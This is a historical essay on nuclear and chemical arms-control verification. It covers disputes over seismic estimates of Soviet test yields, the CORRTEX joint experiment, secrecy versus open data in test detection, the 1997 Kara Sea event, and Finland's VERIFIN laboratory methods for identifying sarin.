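Evernden and John Filson demonstrated the bias in 1971, three years before the treaty. Evernden and a colleague had also published work within the Defense Department on regional differences, and the department cleared it for release. The government still refused to accept the conclusion. In 1976 AFTAC, the Air Force's monitoring office, began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge.

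In 1977 AFTAC's scientific panel unanimously agreed that a correction was needed, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Evernden and Marsh write that the government never explained its choice. According to *The politics of verification*, the panel wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet yields. That aim is defensible for an agency worried about missing a violation, but the smaller correction also made false accusations more likely, and officials then presented the resulting estimates as evidence of cheating.

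To people who distrusted the Soviet Union, the correction looked suspicious. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from 1984, complained that the Carter administration had introduced it to lower the yield estimates instead of challenging Moscow. Tests that had appeared to be around 300 kt now appeared smaller. The magnitudes had also risen, from at most 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 a few years later, which looked as if Moscow was testing how much it could get away with. But a magnitude of 5.8 in Kazakhstan corresponds to only about 60 kt, so the rise began well below the limit.

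Sykes and Cifuentes responded to accusations of Soviet cheating in 1984, reporting that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were almost identical in size and close to 150 kt. Some accusers put them at 260 to 800 kt, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. Livermore, which designed weapons and had no incentive to make a test ban look easy, also concluded that there was no evidence of cheating, and its director repeated this to Congress in 1985.

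*Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, claims that the accusers knew from the start that their charges were false. The published record shows that better estimates were available to them, but not what each official believed. Officials could have honestly suspected violations, because a few tests still came out slightly above the limit.

The treaty required each government, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. Seismologists could then have fitted a formula to Soviet explosions instead of using the one fitted to Nevada tests. But the United States did not ratify, partly because senators doubted that it could measure Soviet yields, and the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

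Combining several kinds of wave would also have helped. Besides P-waves and surface waves, seismologists could use Lg, a strong wave that the Earth's crust traps and guides across continents. If Z methods have independent errors and each is accurate to within a factor K, the combined uncertainty is

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Three methods of estimating an explosion's size, each accurate to a factor of 2, are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5. Officials kept quoting a factor of 2 to Congress because the government had not formally adopted the combined estimates.

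By 1986 the government had revised its correction. Paul Richards told a congressional committee that May that the new position was essentially the one Evernden had reached in a 1977 report. The government nevertheless kept making the accusation it had based on the earlier estimates. On 28 June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency testified that the Soviet Union had committed a "likely violation". At the same hearing, administration witnesses called the study by the Office of Technology Assessment "flawed". The committee asked them for technical evidence, received none, and published a foreword rebuking them. This account comes from *The politics of verification*, co-written by Gregory van der Vink, who had directed the criticized study, but the committee itself wrote the foreword.

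### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with CORRTEX. Before a test, engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the device. The expanding shock wave crushes it, and a recorder measures the cable's remaining length every fraction of a millisecond. The physicist Lamb explains that a larger yield makes the shock wave move faster at first, so engineers can work out the yield from its speed.

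Like seismology, this method infers yield from the motion of rock, although officials described it as a direct measurement. For an explosion near 150 kt, an error of one metre in the distance between cable and device changes the estimate by about 50 kt. The estimate also depends on which milliseconds of data the analyst chooses. For PILEDRIVER, a 62 kt American test in granite, a broad window gave an average of 110 kt, and a narrower one, chosen from experience with that rock, gave 60 kt. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3 for yields above 50 kt in familiar rock. Seismologists argued that they could do as well with the same information about the site.

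In August and September 1988 each country let the other measure one of its explosions. At the American test in Nevada, the two CORRTEX readings were 155 and 163 kt, according to press reports, both above the treaty limit. The Soviet scientists' seismic estimate was 140 kt. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that CORRTEX had detected an American "violation". An error of that size was well within the margin CORRTEX's supporters had claimed for it, but the US government had for years treated similar readings from Kazakhstan as evidence of cheating.

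The Soviet explosion took place on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined its surface-wave and body-wave magnitudes and calculated a yield of 113 kt. They used calibration curves derived before the experiment, so the curves could not have been fitted to its result. By the published constants, an explosion of that size in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.0. For that magnitude, the uncorrected Nevada formula would give a yield of about 360 kt.

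Two explosions were too few to show how widely either method's estimates scatter. In 1989 a Soviet journal published yields for many past tests. A Norwegian array had recorded Lg waves from four of them, and all four seismic estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. NORSAR (1989) reported a study of all 96 known explosions at the Shagan River part of the Kazakh site between 1965 and 1988. The study combined mb with two other measures of size. The United States refused to release the official yield of the Soviet joint test or the yields Moscow had supplied for five earlier tests.

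The experiment showed that each government would admit the other's scientists and equipment to a nuclear test site. It also supported the seismologists' view that explosions at a calibrated site can be measured without a special on-site method. The negotiators nevertheless included on-site measurement in the new verification arrangements. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because it works only if engineers know in advance where the explosion will be. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that officials opposed to a complete ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, since time spent on it delayed discussion of a ban.

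In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging a "likely" violation and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The government had admitted the bias six years after Evernden and Filson's paper, adopted something near the right value roughly nine years later, and softened the accusation nearly four years after that. On 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, sixteen years after Nixon signed it. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later.

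## Open publication and classification in test-detection research

Much of the evidence that corrected American estimates of Soviet tests came from records that any seismologist could obtain. AFTAC, the Air Force office that produced the official estimates, also had stations whose data it kept secret. According to a 1997 National Academies panel, the United States set up both unclassified and classified seismic recording systems in response to the Berkner panel's 1959 report.

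### Two systems side by side

The open part of test-detection work consisted mainly of the WWSSN, whose records anyone could buy, and university research funded by VELA Uniform. The secret part was older. In 1958 the Bethe panel attached to its report a description of the system that AFOAT-1, AFTAC's forerunner, was already running. The index, which survives in Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, lists acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic nets and the sampling of nuclear debris.

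By 1988 AFTAC's network was called the Atomic Energy Detection System, and its stations were positioned to best cover the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment described the network in a few sentences and put its capabilities in a classified annex. The Office expected the open national networks of countries such as Australia, China and Italy to cover the southern hemisphere better than AFTAC.

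AFTAC depended on allies for some of its sites, including a station at Alice Springs in central Australia. The station's data were also supposed to help Australian geologists, but the Nautilus Institute's *Joint Geological and Geophysical Research Station* reports that in practice AFTAC ran the station, with a staff of five in 2016, and that Australia's geological agency appeared to have no role there.

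People and methods moved between open and classified research. The National Academies panel found that almost all the key ideas in seismic monitoring had come from universities. Private contractors then tested them, sometimes on classified monitoring data, before AFTAC put them to use. Most of the contractors' experts were university graduates. From 1991 to 1996, according to the National Research Council, AFTAC also reviewed university proposals for relevance, so it had some say in what open researchers studied.

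### What the government held back

AFTAC combines data from public stations, satellites and its own sensors to draw up a list of suspect events. Outside researchers do not routinely see that list or all of the data behind it, though some may study a difficult case in a classified project.

The government also keeps its monitoring goals secret. They differ from region to region, and the public version is only "a few kilotons evasively tested" in selected areas. An outsider can still work out roughly what such a goal requires. The National Academies panel did so for a 1 kt test near the Chinese site at Lop Nor, where an explosion of that size has an average magnitude of about 4.3. Some explosions come out weaker than average, so a network that is to catch 90 percent of them must reach 0.2 lower. Distant stations usually need to detect events about 0.5 below the size they can identify. Exploding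 the device in a cavity takes off another 1.5 to 1.85:

4.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 − (1.5 to 1.85) ≈ 1.8 to 2.1

Nearby stations may be able to identify nearly everything they detect, which would ease the requirement to between 2.3 and 2.6. All these figures are public, but the government conceals whether AFTAC can detect an event that small near Lop Nor.

The United States also kept the yields of many tests classified. It announced some, such as those of RAINIER and LONGSHOT, but would not release the official yield of the Soviet explosion in the 1988 joint experiment. Some research was published late. The 1971 Nevada comparison, which showed that Ms:mb worked below magnitude 4, did not appear for several years, according to Richards and Zavales. Until then, the result was not available for foreign seismologists to check or negotiators to cite.

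### Reasons for secrecy

Officials have good reason to protect weapon designs. In 1962 a panel under Bethe studied the latest Soviet test series and concluded that the Soviet Union had made its weapons lighter for a given yield and needed a smaller fission device to trigger them. American weapon designers had to assume that Soviet analysts could learn as much from American tests. Protecting designs also complicated seismic research. In March 1961 the United States offered to let Soviet scientists examine the inside of the nuclear devices planned for VELA Uniform, to answer Soviet suspicions about the explosions, but it would have needed new legislation to do so.

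Secrecy about detection thresholds makes cheating harder to plan. With the published constants for the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, half a unit of magnitude corresponds to a factor of more than four in yield. A government that did not know whether AFTAC could detect events of magnitude 2.5 or only 3 would not know whether the largest test it could hide was, say, 1 kt or more than 4 kt. If it knew the threshold, the location of every station and how noisy each site was, it could choose the time and place of a test with more confidence.

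Publishing a detection threshold may help a cheat less than it seems to. The Office of Technology Assessment defined the threshold as the magnitude at which there was a 90 percent chance that at least four stations would detect an event. A very clear signal at a single station could be enough to start a search, so a cautious cheat would have to stay well below the published figure.

The published figures were also too pessimistic for years. For small events, seismologists averaged the magnitudes only from stations that had recorded the event and left out those where noise had hidden it. In the Office's example, all six stations together would give a magnitude of 4.0, but the three that detect the event average 4.5. Small Soviet events turned out to be 0.2 to 0.4 magnitude units smaller than analysts had thought, so the networks had been detecting explosions about half as large as their operators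 claimed.

The need to protect intelligence sources is harder to assess from outside because most of the evidence for and against it is also secret. AFTAC's stations, the satellites and any human informants support one another, and an official who explains why a tremor looks suspicious may reveal what the United States can detect at a foreign test site.

### What openness corrected, and what it missed

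Supporters of open research argue that outsiders catch mistakes. Scientists caught one in 1958, when a record from Alaska contradicted the Atomic Energy Commission's figure for how far away stations had detected the RAINIER test. Withholding data could also lead others to reject a result that was probably correct, as Albert Latter did with the Soviet report on the Kirgizia explosion of 1960.

Releasing data sometimes helped opponents of a test ban. The HARDTACK II results gave them new arguments, although only two of the eight underground explosions, BLANCA at 19 kt and LOGAN at 5 kt, had produced enough seismic data to judge the monitoring system. But because the United States released yields and readings, both sides could calculate magnitudes from the same explosions, and historians can still see where they disagreed.

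Open records are also useful only if someone examines them. On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test. Six of the new American-sponsored stations and one Swedish station recorded it, and a Swedish defence report of 1962 apparently identified it as nuclear. In February 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission announced another Soviet underground test, which newspapers widely reported as the first. Supporters of a test ban praised the quick detection, but few if any of them knew about the October explosion. Lists of Soviet tests did not generally include that explosion as the first underground test until the 1980s.

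By then independent seismologists were using open records to challenge the government in public. In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, published in *Scientific American*, Sykes and Evernden (1982) argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even if a country took extreme measures to hide its tests. Sykes, Paul Richards and others made similar arguments at congressional hearings. They could not see all of AFTAC's evidence, and their opponents could easily point this out.

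Senators heard much the same conclusion about Soviet test yields from people with access to classified information as from people without it. In February 1987 Livermore's director wrote to Senator Claiborne Pell that a Defense Intelligence Agency review panel had judged seismic evidence the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields. Three days later Milo Nordyke, who led Livermore's treaty verification programme, told a Senate committee in open session that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150 kt limit.

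The Office of Technology Assessment added a simple check by applying the same yield-estimation methods to Soviet and American tests. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the 150 kt limit, and so did about the same number of American tests. A classified estimate covering only Soviet tests would not have shown this similarity. The US government still did not soften its accusation of Soviet violations until 1990.

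### The tremor in the Kara Sea

On 28 August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the CTBT, the *Washington Times* quoted Pentagon officials who had "high confidence" that Russia had exploded a nuclear device. The event took place on 16 August near the Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and the officials put its yield at between 100 and 1,000 tons, according to the Arms Control Association. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts also initially told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion. Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology.

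Seismologists outside the American government could examine the event for themselves. In Norway, Ringdal and colleagues (1997) quickly placed it under the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, an American analysis, relied on data from two stations of the open Global Seismographic Network, in Finland and on Spitsbergen. P-waves travel faster than S-waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. Comparing the gap at the Finnish station with those from past nuclear tests put the event at least 80 km east of the test site, and data from the Spitsbergen station confirmed that it was under the sea.

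These extra stations mattered because the treaty's own network had no data that day from ARCESS, a sensitive array in northern Norway. According to the 1997 *Nature* commentary *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, the technical systems still performed very well, but the responsible American agencies "could have done better".

AFTAC's side of the government may have gotten the science right. Nilsen (1997) wrote that by mid-September a classified Air Force report had concluded that the event was most likely a small earthquake. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*, a seismologist said that government sources agreed with what academics had found in public data. Yet according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test.

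On 4 November the CIA published the findings of an outside panel, which judged that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear but could not say for certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. The Federation of American Scientists (1997) argued that unclassified records from several countries were enough to call it an earthquake. It blamed a few officials for leaking outdated and misleading information, and added that senior officials found it difficult to say the allegation was false once it had reached them.

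The CIA's panel also concluded that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August. Seismologists could not confirm or refute that from records of a tremor 130 km away. Knowing about the activity may have made analysts more likely to interpret the seismic data as a nuclear test. But if Russia had tested a weapon there, a public seismic network might have recorded only an ambiguous signal, and the same intelligence would have been valuable.

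### Who may see the treaty's data

The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the test ban treaty to enter into force, now runs a much larger network. In September 2025, 307 of its planned 321 facilities were collecting data, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*. The network records seismic waves, sound in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material, and sends about 36 gigabytes of data a day to Vienna.

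According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the data belong to the member states, and any state that has signed the treaty has full access to the raw data and the analysed bulletins. Each state then judges for itself whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion. Access matters most to states without spy satellites or an agency like AFTAC, but it is of little use without trained analysts. The CTBTO therefore helps states set up secure accounts and national data centres, installs equipment and trains staff, particularly in the poorest countries and small island states.

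Scientists have weaker rights. The treaty tells states to keep confidential any data they receive in confidence, but it also states that nothing in it should be read as "restricting the international exchange of data for scientific purposes". During a trial of the network in the mid-1990s, the American national data centre, which AFTAC was to operate, considered three ways of opening the seismic data:

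- a web page where researchers could request data
- selected stretches of recording, sent to the Geological Survey for earthquake work
- all the signals, sent continuously to the archive that American university seismologists already used

In practice, only limited data were released, mostly from American stations. The National Academies panel attributed this partly to technical problems and partly to the lack of a clear policy on international data. It urged the government to support open distribution, warning that research would suffer badly if only a small group of Americans with defence or energy contracts could use the data.

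Member states chose a more restrictive arrangement. Under the rules in the CTBTO's *vDec*, an organisation, and generally not an individual, applies for data for a specific scientific project. If the CTBTO approves the project, every participant must sign a confidentiality contract. The data are free, but researchers receive only what the study needs, limited to set dates and a set area. No more than three people may request data under a contract, and their nationalities are recorded. Researchers may publish their results, but they may not publish the raw data or share them with anyone else.

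The arrangement benefits the CTBTO as well as outside scientists, who help it improve its algorithms and data quality, according to *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science*, a 2018 conference abstract. But a reader who doubts a published result cannot get the recordings from its author and must apply for a separate contract. A seismologist checking a sudden accusation like the one in 1997 would also need approval first, which makes quick replication difficult.

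Other sources partly make up for this. A host country can release data from its own treaty stations, and the recordings of the Global Seismographic Network are open to everyone. *Providing Data for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* describes a collection of over 100,000 recordings of nuclear explosions, drawn only from open sources and including some digitised from old paper and film.

### What foreign scientists needed to check

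AFTAC's stations and the exact American monitoring goals remained secret while diplomats negotiated the CTBT, and 142 countries had signed it by February 1997. Foreign governments were evidently willing to accept a shared monitoring system without knowing everything the United States could detect. Each would receive the system's data, and many had seismologists who could check its results against data from other stations.

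Seismologists needed recordings from instruments whose behaviour they understood, and such recordings were scarce during the magnitude dispute of 1959. In 1997 Norwegian scientists could locate the Kara Sea event without relying on the American or Russian government.

Seismologists also needed to know the yields of enough explosions to convert magnitudes into kilotons. Governments could provide these without publishing every yield or revealing anything about a weapon's design. By 1996, a study by Adushkin had used announced yields to calculate the average magnitude of a 150 kt explosion at five test sites that had belonged to four nuclear powers, ranging from 5.74 in Nevada to 6.12 in Kazakhstan. Because those yields were public, anyone who doubted an estimate could repeat the calculation.

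Secret evidence is useful for deciding where to look, but when an accusation rests only on such evidence, other governments have to trust the accuser. The public record may exaggerate the failures of secret analysis, because classified assessments that settle a doubt are seldom reported. Still, in both the yield dispute and the Kara Sea case, American officials made accusations that open records later undermined, and they were slow to withdraw them.

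## Finland's chemical weapons verification project, from 1973 to the treaty and after

In 1973, when no treaty stopped countries from owning chemical weapons, a group of Finnish chemists under Professor Jorma K. Miettinen began working out how inspectors could recognise them. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and in 1994 the project became a permanent institute, the Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention (VERIFIN). The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Finnish chemists worked outside the military and made their results public from the beginning, unlike American research on nuclear test detection, which was partly secret.

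### Why Finland took on the task

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but left governments free to stockpile it. Talks on a fuller ban began in Geneva in 1968. According to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the negotiators took up biological weapons first because many governments thought those had little military value and would be easier to give up. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contained no verification measures, but it obliged its members to continue negotiating about chemical weapons. Gas had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, and governments were unlikely to destroy their stocks on trust. In 1973, the year the Finnish project began, SIPRI's *Chemical Disarmament* set out the main problems of checking a ban, after meetings between scientists from East and West.

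Finland was neutral in the Cold War and has told the United Nations that it possesses no weapons of mass destruction (Finland, 2005). The Committee on Disarmament (1982) listed it among eight non-members that took part in its working group on chemical weapons. A small country without a full seat could hardly broker a deal between the superpowers, but it could offer laboratory work that both might accept, and this was probably much of the attraction. Tuomioja (2013), in *Finland and Arms Control*, a speech he gave as foreign minister, called Finland a "staunch supporter" of permanent multilateral institutions, but he was describing Finnish policy forty years later, and officials in 1973 may have had other reasons.

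The chemists were independent of the army, but less so of the government. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs at first provided all the money, according to the University of Helsinki's *The Finnish Blue Book is a unique manual for identifying chemical warfare agents*. The ministry also kept some influence over the work. The governing board that served until March 2026 had a senior ministry official as chairman and a colonel of the Defence Forces as a member, according to VERIFIN.

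Miettinen recruited people from neighbouring fields. Marjatta Rautio had written her doctoral thesis on barbiturates before he asked her to join, according to the University of Helsinki's *Marjatta Rautio*. She gradually moved from the laboratory to international meetings and headed VERIFIN from 1994. Markku Mesilaakso, a structural chemist, joined the project in 1992, took his doctorate on methods for analysing chemical agents and later became the institute's acting director. Paula Vanninen came from the drug company Orion in 1996 and ran the institute's research for more than 25 years. She said of her colleagues that people who come to the institute stay for the rest of their lives.

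### How a chemist identifies sarin

If inspectors suspect that someone has released sarin, a nerve agent, on a patch of ground, they collect soil, water or wipes from surfaces, and may analyse them on the spot with portable instruments. If doubts remain, they can send samples to an outside laboratory, provided the inspected state agrees. These samples carry only a code, so the laboratory does not know where they came from (Mesilaakso 2005, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chemicals Analysis*).

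To get the traces out of the soil, the chemists first shake one portion with an organic solvent, which dissolves sarin, and another with water, which dissolves the acids that sarin breaks down into. They then evaporate most of the liquid to concentrate the traces, because ten grams of soil containing one part per million of a chemical hold only ten micrograms of it.

Next they inject the extract into a gas chromatograph, an oven with a long, thin tube inside. A stream of gas carries the vapour along the tube, and compounds that cling more strongly to its coating come out later. This separates the agent from any diesel fuel or pesticide in the same soil. At the end of the tube, a mass spectrometer hits each compound with electrons, breaks it into charged fragments and records their masses. Sarin, which has a molecular mass of 140, produces a strong peak at 99 and another at 125, the mass of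 the molecule without one methyl group (15). Software compares the pattern with a library of known spectra.

Sarin rarely survives for long in damp soil, because water breaks it down in two steps:

sarin + water → isopropyl methylphosphonic acid (IMPA) + hydrogen fluoride

IMPA + water → methylphosphonic acid (MPA) + isopropanol

Sarin breaks down fairly quickly into IMPA, which breaks down very slowly into MPA, so chemists can find IMPA long after the sarin has gone. *Analysis of Organophosphorus-Based Nerve Agent Degradation Products by Gas Chromatography-Mass Spectrometry (GC-MS)* explains that these small acids travel badly through a gas chromatograph, so chemists first convert them into compounds that pass through more easily, a step called derivatization. One common method replaces each acidic hydrogen, of which IMPA has one and MPA has two, with a silicon-containing group that adds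 72 to the mass.

| Compound | Mass | Mass after derivatization | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 140 | Not needed | The agent itself |
| IMPA | 138 | 210 | Sarin, since other common nerve agents leave different acids at this stage |
| MPA | 96 | 240 | One of several nerve agents, or an industrial chemical with the same core |

All three compounds contain a phosphorus atom bonded directly to a methyl group, and water hardly breaks that bond. The treaty's lists of controlled chemicals include a broad family defined by this kind of bond, so the treaty covers both acids even though neither is a weapon.

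The lists cover far more chemicals than they have entries. Mesilaakso counts 57 entries, of which 15 are whole families. In the family that includes the nerve agent VX, one position on the molecule can hold hydrogen or any alkyl group of up to ten carbon atoms. There are 879 such groups even without counting those with rings, so with hydrogen that position has at least 880 options. Two other parts of the molecule allow four choices each, which gives 880 × 4 × 4 = 14,080 chemicals, before counting salts and more irregular variants. No library holds spectra for all of them, and chemists may have to make a suspected compound to confirm a match. A short Finnish paper for the negotiators, *Working paper on the relation of verification to the scope* (1982), had raised the connection between the breadth of a ban and the difficulty of checking it.

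A good laboratory can therefore identify an agent with far more certainty than a seismologist can classify a small tremor, though getting a sample is difficult. According to the University of Helsinki, chemists can detect a release hundreds of kilometres downwind, but a sealed shell in a bunker gives off nothing. Inspectors could not use the Finnish methods to work out where to look, and only a treaty could give them the right to enter.

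### Blue Books and comparison tests

Between 1977 and 1994 the project published 22 reports, which became known as the Blue Books. VERIFIN's *Blue Book* lists them, starting with general reports and the systematic identification of agents, followed by trace analysis, standard procedures, computer methods, comparison tests and training. Finland's diplomats sent the volumes to the negotiators in Geneva. Kurittu (1982) submitted one, on agents that contain no phosphorus, with the *Letter dated 27 July 1982 addressed to the Chairman of the Committee*. The Committee on Disarmament soon received another, on the chemicals used to make chemical weapons and the products into which some of them break down.

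Two laboratories following the same handbook might still reach different results. If one found sarin and the other did not, the inspected state could dismiss both. In 1959 American and Soviet seismologists had argued over the same explosions partly because their instruments were not comparable. The Finns addressed the same problem in chemistry with round-robin tests, in which a coordinator sends matching samples to many laboratories and compares their reports.

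*Letter dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland* (Hynninen, 1992) gave the negotiators the results of the third comparison test, in which laboratories from 15 countries analysed samples imitating those from a military site. Another report, on water and soil, followed in 1993. In 1994 the provisional secretariat of the future Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) ran its own comparison test, and the last of the original Blue Books came out. The OPCW's regular proficiency tests began in 1996, according to *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use as Chemical Warfare Agents* (2025).

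In the current tests, the organisers add several chemicals to soil or liquid at 1 to 50 parts per million. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification of Unknowns* reports that they often add diesel fuel or similar material to make the analysis harder. A laboratory must identify each chemical by at least two techniques, and it fails if it names a wrong chemical. VERIFIN's staff recently had two weeks to analyse six samples and stopped all other work to do it.

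A laboratory that does well enough can become a designated laboratory, to which the OPCW may send real samples. It needs formal accreditation and must take a test at least once in most years. Its last three results must be three As, or two As and a B. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, up from the 18 that Mesilaakso counted in 2005. Four of the 29 are temporarily suspended, apparently those in India, Japan, Poland and Romania that had recently received a C or D. The list includes two laboratories each from the United States, Russia and China, and one from Iran, so laboratories from states that distrust one another take the same tests.

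VERIFIN says it was designated in 1996, but the OPCW's members did not adopt the rules for designation until May 1997. The 1996 date may refer to its accreditation, which it received that year.

In 1988 the project also began a database of reference spectra called VERIFY. According to the University of Helsinki, the OPCW chose it as its official reference database. Tuomioja more modestly credited VERIFIN with an active part in creating and updating the OPCW's database.

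### The project's share in the treaty

The negotiations made little progress in the project's first decade. SIPRI reports that East-West relations deteriorated in the late 1970s, that governments remained far apart on verification, and that talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced no breakthrough. In 1984 the negotiators agreed on the structure of a draft treaty, based on an American proposal. In new talks that began in 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged detailed data on their stockpiles, promised to destroy them under verification, and agreed that the United States would stop making a new type of chemical munition. Meanwhile, Iraq's use of gas against Iran had made a treaty more urgent. According to SIPRI, the threat of chemical attack in the 1991 Gulf War enabled the negotiators to finish in September 1992.

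None of these steps followed from a result in a Finnish laboratory, and the chemistry was well advanced years before the politics allowed an agreement. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, concluded that political change in the Soviet Union was critical to the outcome, more so than the general wish for a compromise. He also found that verification was an overriding concern for most delegations, which is the best argument for the project's importance. Governments that cared so much about checking would have found it harder to sign a treaty whose inspectors had no agreed way to identify what they found.

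By comparison, a group of government experts reported in 1994 that verification measures for the ban on biological weapons were possible, but talks on a verification protocol broke down in 2001. A favourable technical finding was not enough to produce an agreement.

The chemical industry's support also mattered, because the treaty obliges civilian companies to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections, and they could have lobbied against it at home. Moss's account of the negotiations covers Australia's dealings with the industry, along with the US-Soviet memorandum signed in Wyoming and an Australian compromise draft. Companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Under the treaty, inspectors use instruments that can hide everything except the chemicals they are looking for, a method called blinded analysis. The method depends on good reference data of the kind the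 Finns had spent years collecting. It was at most one of several reasons for the industry to accept inspections.

Other governments also paid for research. The Canadian Government's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987), which the University of Saskatchewan carried out under contract, examined what an inspectorate would have to do. Several defence laboratories knew how to analyse nerve agents, and negotiators could probably have found the chemical methods without Finland. Finland's neutral university group, which published openly, would have been harder to replace as the organiser of tests in which military laboratories from rival blocs might take part. From 1976 an international group of seismologists did similar work, preparing a monitoring system for a nuclear test ban.

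Finland's clearest contribution came after governments had agreed on the treaty. The provisional secretariat could run its first comparison test within about a year of the signing, and the treaty's members adopted rules for designating laboratories within a month of its entry into force. Without two decades of procedures and trial rounds, the new organisation would have had to develop much of this while already carrying out inspections.

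### VERIFIN since the treaty

The project's expertise was useful even before the treaty took effect. After the Gulf War, the United Nations set up a commission to supervise Iraq's disarmament. In 1992 Rautio travelled to Al Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons factory, and trained Iraqi chemists to measure sarin.

VERIFIN's largest test came in 2013, after a sarin attack in Damascus on 21 August. The United Nations sent samples to four laboratories, in Finland, Sweden, Germany and Switzerland. According to the University of Helsinki's *The best laboratory in the world was awarded*, the UN wanted VERIFIN's results in six days and a 400-page report within two weeks. Such work is normally anonymous, but an official accidentally named the four countries. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* describes how Dutch and German laboratories separately confirmed sarin poisoning from one victim's tissues.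 Since 2016 the OPCW has also run annual tests on biomedical samples. VERIFIN is now designated for both environmental and biomedical samples and takes part in trial tests on biological toxins. Its accreditation runs until October 2028, and it earned an A in each of the three environmental tests it took between 2023 and 2025.

Identifying sarin does not show who used it, so some of VERIFIN's newest research aims to help investigators trace an agent to its source. Finland's *National Statement* (2026) welcomed the result of one investigation into responsibility, an OPCW report of January 2026 that held the Syrian air force responsible for an attack in Kafr Zeita in October 2016. Forensic Magazine's *Researcher Develops Methods, Uniform Standards for Chemical Forensics* reports on VERIFIN research in a doctoral thesis by Solja Säde, from 2025 or later. She made compounds from starting materials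 bought from different suppliers, then used statistical methods to link the impurities in each product to the supplier. She also helped to develop a standard sample for checking that instruments work well enough for this purpose, and compared results from 11 laboratories around the world. Tracing an agent from a battlefield is harder than matching a product to known suppliers, because investigators may have no sample from the maker.

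The institute also keeps the handbook up to date. Thirty laboratories and more than 100 authors and reviewers worked on the 2023 Blue Book, which has 1,293 pages and covers newer agents and criminal investigation. Its contributors included laboratories in China, India and the United States.

Training has had more mixed results. By 2013 over 900 chemists from 133 countries had attended VERIFIN's courses. *VERIFIN Training Programme on Verification of Chemical Weapons* (2011), an evaluation by outside consultants for the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, found that the teaching was useful and of high quality, and that it had helped developing countries prepare the declarations the treaty requires. But the consultants thought the programme fitted poorly with the development policy under which Finland funded it, because those countries worried more about pollution than chemical weapons.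 They recommended strengthening institutions instead of training individuals. The OPCW's list of designated laboratories for 2026 still includes none in Africa.

Funding remains a concern. Tuomioja said in 2013 that the ministry provided most of VERIFIN's funds, and the institute still describes itself as mainly ministry-funded. According to the university's article about the Syrian samples, however, the ministry provided 40 percent, and the rest came from sources such as European Union programmes. These statements may not cover the same funds. Vanninen called the constant applications for funding the only drawback of her job.

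## Scientists designing a monitoring system before negotiations, 1976 to 1996

In July 1973, seismologists met at the disarmament conference in Geneva to discuss how to monitor underground nuclear tests. Experts had held such meetings there since 1958. Two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided afterwards that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete and that experts had to work together continuously, under a mandate from the diplomats. Sweden put the idea to the conference, which on 22 July 1976 created the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events. The conference did not begin negotiating a test ban until 1994.

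### What the group could discuss

Console (2025), an Italian member of the group, writes in *The GSE Story* that its mandate was to specify an international monitoring system with a global network of existing and planned seismic stations, a way of sending their data promptly, and centres to process the data. The group had no power to negotiate. Dahlman (2013) writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that nobody saw its work as a substitute for political talks or as a commitment to start them.

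For political reasons, the governments also limited the group to seismology, so it did not design networks to detect fallout or sound waves. The mandate did not address how small an explosion a treaty should cover or how many inspections it should allow, the questions that had divided governments in the early 1960s. Governments that disagreed about a ban could still let their scientists discuss stations and data formats.

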